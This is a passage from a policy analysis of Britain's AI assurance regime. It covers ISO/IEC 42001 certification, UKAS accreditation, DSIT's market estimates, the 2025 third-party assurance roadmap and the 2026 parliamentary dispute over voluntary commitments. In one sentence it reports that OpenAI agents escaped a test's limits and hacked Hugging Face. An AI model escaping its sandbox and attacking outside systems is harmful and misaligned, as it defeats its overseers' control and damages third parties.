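Only the governance example in the table relies on a technical standard, which does not fit DSIT's claim that assurance without standards is merely advice. Data protection law can serve as a benchmark because it is public and binding. A proprietary framework is harder to defend as a benchmark, since one company may have written it without anyone else's agreement.

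The mismatch in the impact assessment example, between an accredited outside body and self-assessment, appears in both the web version and the PDF (marked version 1.1). DSIT may have repeated the provider from the governance example by mistake.

The governance example is consistent, but no firm could follow it when the guide came out because UKAS had not yet accredited anyone to certify firms against ISO/IEC 42001.

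### Accredited certification since 2024

UKAS developed its accreditation through a pilot. In September 2025, it reported that seven certification bodies were close to finishing and 12 more were applying. It was observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. BSI (2025) announced on 17 November that it had become the first body to gain the accreditation, 21 months after DSIT published the guide. UKAS said it had assessed BSI's technical capability and management system during and after the pilot. ISOQAR had gained accreditation by March 2026, and LRQA has also gained it. UKAS has ended the pilot and now handles applications as part of its normal operations.

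The standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems*, was published in July 2025, 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001. In its description of the British edition, BSI linked the need for specific competence criteria to the newness of the market. An auditor used to checking a factory's quality procedures might not recognise a badly designed bias test.

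UKAS has also begun to accredit the certification of individuals. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government noted that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certifications of competence in AI assurance. On 18 August 2026, the training and certification company PECB gained UKAS accreditation for its schemes for people who implement or audit AI management systems (PECB, 2026).

BSI's Algorithm Auditing and Dataset Testing service comes closer to checking a product. BSI examines a system's algorithms, models and datasets to verify that the system works as intended, and uses TR 24027 to standardise how it measures bias. The UK government suggested that a future certification against TR 24027 could show that providers' audits were consistent and replicable. But someone would first have to turn the information in the technical report into requirements, which would mean choosing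 among its metrics.

### The case against certifying too early

The UK government concluded in 2025 that the standards available for accredited certification were "limited in number and scope", and that this would probably limit how much accreditation could improve quality. Standards existed for performance testing, bias audit, risk assessment and AI cyber security, but many were new and few organisations had adopted them.

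The government considered process certification, a quality mark for the way a provider carries out a technique such as a bias audit. Its main concern was that best practice was still emerging, so certification could imply a consensus that did not exist. Certification could also discourage providers from updating their methods, and would be difficult to apply to services tailored to each client. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of IT products, certification took an average of six months to a year, and many firms opted out because of the expense. The government chose to begin by building an AI assurance profession.

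TR 24027 supports the concern about consensus. If one certified provider used equality of opportunity and another used demographic parity, a buyer would see the same quality mark on audits that could reach opposite conclusions about the same sift. Delaying certification, however, leaves buyers with little to help them tell a careful audit from a poor one. A certificate that named the metric and expired after a year would reduce the risk of false consensus, though yearly renewal would add to the expense that already deters small firms.

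## What happened after publication, 2024 to 2026

DSIT followed the guide with advice for particular sectors. In March 2024 it published guidance for companies that buy and use AI for recruitment, where buyers had often left suppliers to check the systems. It wrote the sector guidance for readers without technical training. Eight months later, DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) promised versions for other sectors, including financial services, "in the near future".

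In the same document, DSIT announced AI Management Essentials, a free self-assessment tool for firms in any sector. DSIT intended the tool to condense ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and the American risk management framework into a baseline that a small firm could follow. It modelled the tool on Cyber Essentials, the government's basic cyber security scheme. It also wanted to write the tool into government procurement, so that public bodies could use the results when choosing suppliers. A firm's assessment of itself is weak evidence, but a procurement rule would give suppliers a reason to complete one.

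DSIT planned to put the tool on an AI Assurance Platform, together with the guide and the Portfolio. It was also working with American and British measurement institutes on a Terminology Tool to compare the terms different countries use. The next actions the government set out in September 2025 did not include the tool, the platform or the Terminology Tool.

On GOV.UK, DSIT promised to update the guide regularly to reflect feedback, changes in regulation and new best practice, but on 7 July 2026 the guide's page still listed only the original publication of 12 February 2024. The guide therefore predates both the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems and the first British accreditation of such a body.

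### Counting the assurance market

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* also contained the government's first economic analysis of the AI assurance market, which the consultancy Frontier Economics carried out. Another firm, DG Cities, ran an online survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries and interviewed 30 senior leaders in recruitment, finance and self-driving vehicles. A third firm ran focus groups with 35 members of the public.

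DSIT estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in Britain:

- 225 AI developers;
- 182 diversified firms, for which assurance is one business among several;
- 84 specialised assurance companies;
- 33 firms that had adopted AI and did assurance in-house.

Together these firms employed an estimated 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added (GVA), the value of what a firm produces minus the cost of the goods and services it buys to produce it. The specialised companies accounted for £0.36 billion of this. An earlier government study had found only 17 specialised companies, and DSIT took the rise to 84 as a sign of rapid growth, though some of the rise could reflect different counting methods. The totals exclude universities and charities.

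The UK government's 2025 roadmap gives 524 companies in its foreword, but its introduction says the 2024 study identified "an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms". The study contains no such figure, and no combination of its four groups adds up to 161. Perhaps 161 counts only firms based in Britain, while 524 includes foreign firms that sell there, but the government did not explain the difference. The larger number is safer to quote because DSIT published its breakdown.

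The forecasts are even less reliable. DSIT calculated that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it grew at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many barriers remained. But in the foreword to the same study, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that reaching that figure depended on government action. The roadmap then put the potential at over £18.8 billion if Britain dealt with the barriers to widespread AI adoption, but showed no calculation. From a base of £1.01 billion in 2024, the first forecast implies growth of about 18.5% a year for eleven years, and the second about 30%.

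The survey is more useful for judging whether the guide had an audience. Nearly all the business leaders were familiar with risk assessment (98%) and compliance audit (94%), but far fewer knew of bias audit (62%) or conformity assessment (61%). Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their organisation's AI systems complied with existing British regulations. Frontier Economics found that most customers bought assurance to protect their reputation, much as the CDEI had found in 2021.

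Members of the public told the researchers that they would not trust assurance delivered only by a developer with a profit motive, but developers were the largest group of assurance suppliers. DSIT said this was because developers can see how a model was built and tested, while an outside assessor has to ask for that information.

### The 2025 roadmap

DSIT had promised a plan for independent assessors by the end of 2024. The government published it on 3 September 2025 as the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which identified four barriers.

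The first problem was that customers could not easily judge the quality of an assurance service. The standards and accreditation that might have helped them were still being developed.

Assurance firms, especially small ones, told the government that they struggled to find and keep suitable staff. The Alan Turing Institute studied the role of AI auditors and found that they need to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Auditors who review governance need more leadership and strategy skills, while those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge. Firms were training auditors themselves because outside courses were expensive or of little practical use.

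Access to information was the third barrier. Clients worried about commercial secrets, or did not keep records in a form an assessor could use. Some did not know what an assessor needed and feared handing over too much. The government's sources on this barrier included *Code and conduct*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's study of third-party auditing.

What an audit can establish depends on how much the assessor can see. In the invented recruitment sift, an auditor who receives only the employer's documents can confirm that the employer has a bias policy. With the applicants' records and results, the auditor can calculate the gap between the ethnic groups. Finding out how the model uses home addresses may require access to the model itself. One technical way to provide access is a secure enclave, which lets an assessor test a system without exposing confidential material. The AI Security Institute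 (AISI), the government body that tests the most advanced models, had piloted one with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

The last barrier was the difficulty of innovating in assurance. AI was changing quickly, and assessors had little insight into how developers built new systems and weak market incentives to invest in new methods.

The government compared three ways to improve quality: building a profession of qualified individuals, certifying the processes that assessors use, and accrediting assurance firms. It judged the market too immature for certification or accreditation, mainly because methods and standards were unsettled, whereas work on a profession could begin before they were settled. The government pointed to the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets a standard of competence for individuals and allows for specialisms. It chose auditing as a likely first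 specialism because auditing was relatively mature.

The immaturity of AI assurance will also cause problems for an assurance profession. Examiners would have to decide whether a proper bias audit compares ethnic groups across all applicants or within each area. The government acknowledged some of this. It thought an immediate professional regulator might be premature, and asked first for a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework.

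A larger weakness is that all four barriers concern supply. In 2024 DSIT had listed limited demand as a separate problem, to be addressed through the platform and AI Management Essentials. The government said in the roadmap that its other work on assurance would continue. But the new actions would mostly help assessors improve and become easier to identify, and they gave firms that saw no reason to hire an assessor in 2024 few new reasons to do so.

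### The consortium and the fund

The AI Assurance Consortium, the body that was to build the profession, took nine months to appear, launching on 9 June 2026 (Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, 2026). BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, chairs it, and techUK leads its Industry Advisory Group. techUK wrote in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and AISI would anchor the work on measurement and innovation.

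BCS has experience that the consortium needs, but it also has an interest in the result. Before becoming chair, it called for the registration of AI assurance professionals, and it already awards a certificate in ethical AI.

| Barrier | What the government promised in September 2025 | Position in late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | A consortium and a voluntary code of ethics | Consortium running; code in preparation |
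| Skills | A skills and competencies framework | In preparation |
| Information access | A map of what assessors need from clients | In preparation |
| Innovation | An £11 million fund, opening in spring 2026 | A new measurement centre; fund apparently not yet open |

The position in the table comes from techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for an event on 28 September. The consortium has until about June 2027 to finish its first-year tasks, so the lack of a finished product after less than four months is not a failure. The fund's spring date, however, had passed, and techUK was still planning to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), a database entry last updated in July, also says the fund "will issue" the money.

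In January 2026 the government announced a related project, the Centre for AI Measurement, led by the National Physical Laboratory, to develop ways of testing AI systems and help firms validate new assurance products. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), gives a value of £10.5 million before VAT for four years from April 2026. The department awarded the contract without competition, saying that no other supplier was a reasonable alternative.

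It is unclear how much of the £11 million fund is left after this contract. NPL called the centre "a cornerstone" of the fund, but DSIT did not mention the fund in the notice. If the contract is paid from the fund, about £500,000 before VAT remains for everyone else. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* offered attendees information on "future funding and support opportunities" but gave no amount.

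DSIT's targets for the centre are modest. NPL must produce at least three research outputs a year and hold at least three events or other outside engagements. Meeting them would not show that any of the centre's tools work, or that an assessor has used one.

techUK is more hopeful about demand. It says that investors now ask for evidence of assurance before they buy into a company, that insurers take it into account when deciding on cover, and that buyers increasingly write AI governance into contracts. Pressure of this kind could do some of the work of a law. But techUK gives no figures, and its members include companies that sell assurance.

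### The end of DSIT

The government abolished DSIT in July 2026. It moved AI strategy and AISI to the Cabinet Office and created a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Responsibility for AI is now split between the two departments: in September a parliamentary committee chair addressed the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, at both. techUK's programme for 28 September still listed DSIT as the consortium's supporter.

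By then ministers and MPs were arguing mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which DSIT had covered in one short box in the guide. Their attention had turned to AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own. In July, several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the incident and asked whether the government still considered AI companies' voluntary commitments sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

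AISI depends on those commitments because it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

### The dispute over voluntary assurance

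On 12 October, Narayan (2026) set out the government's position in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, telling Parliament that Britain could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their own technology. He pointed to AISI's independent testing, and said that talks with the developers and the US government had preserved AISI's access to models before release. He promised a plan for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, and said ministers were considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, could cover near-miss reporting. He also said he would explore how British hardware expertise could help verify developers' claims.

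Narayan did not mention the assurance roadmap, the consortium or the market. He did not announce any power for AISI to demand a model, although the government had said in the 2024 King's Speech that it intended to place binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful systems.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up that omission five weeks later in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The committee found that the framework lacks, among other things, independent verification of developers' safety claims, statutory powers over access to models, compulsory incident reporting and any power to halt a deployment.

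The committee agreed with Narayan that AISI's work is valuable but disagreed about how much AISI can achieve through cooperation, since it is not a regulator. If AISI's scientists judge a model unsafe and the developer judges it safe, nobody has the power to stop the release. The committee suggested that Britain might need several measures together, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

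The committee also wrote that Britain could become a global leader in exporting AI assurance. A legal requirement for independent verification would support that goal by giving assessors paying customers at home, provided that Parliament let private firms do the work. The market forecasts are harder to reconcile with a purely voluntary system. But most of the AI developers concerned are American or Chinese, and the committee noted that they lie outside British jurisdiction. Britain could set conditions for selling a model in the country, but would find it harder to control how a foreign company trains one.

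The prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved closer to the committee's assessment on 30 November. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and called on nations to unite behind that principle. The business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, published their exchange as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). In it, Burnham quoted a letter in which AISI reported that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models. He called the day the start of a "new conversation about AI".

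None of this offers much help to someone whom a faulty screening tool has rejected for a job. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) deals more closely with the systems DSIT had in mind when it wrote the guide. The committee heard about AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities. It found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them.

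The human rights committee also objected that powerful developers can pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems. This worsens the problem of access to information identified in the roadmap. An employer that buys a system to sift job applicants may be liable for its results, while the developer holds the information an auditor would need to explain them. Better-trained auditors and a voluntary code of ethics would not change that unless the employer could insist on access in its contract.

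Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri proposed to join the two halves of the policy by giving AISI a central role in the commercial market. Under their plan, assessors would adopt Inspect, AISI's free software for testing AI models, as a common tool, which would lower costs for new firms. AISI would also help set assurance requirements for public procurement, especially for critical infrastructure, where Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect the government to want British assessors. UKAS would then certify the firms that met the requirements, though in practice a certifier accredited by UKAS would probably do this.

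The procurement part is the most promising because it addresses demand. The Ada Lovelace Institute had suggested procurement conditions in 2023, and DSIT had planned something similar for AI Management Essentials. A government buyer can require an independent assessment without waiting for a new law.

The case for giving the job to AISI is weaker. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that no other public body is better placed. They attribute the assurance sector's 12,500 jobs and £1 billion a year to an ecosystem that grew up around AISI and the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Those figures come from DSIT's 2024 study, which counted AI developers and diversified firms of every kind and did not attribute their growth to AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also date the roadmap's forecast of nearly £20 billion to 2030, but the government's date was 2035.

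AISI specialises in the security risks of the most advanced models. Inspect can show how a model responds to a set of tests, but the gap between ethnic groups in the hypothetical sift came from where applicants lived. An auditor would need the applicants' records to find it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that the role would take AISI beyond its current remit, and warn against overstretching its technical staff, which the government puts at more than 100.
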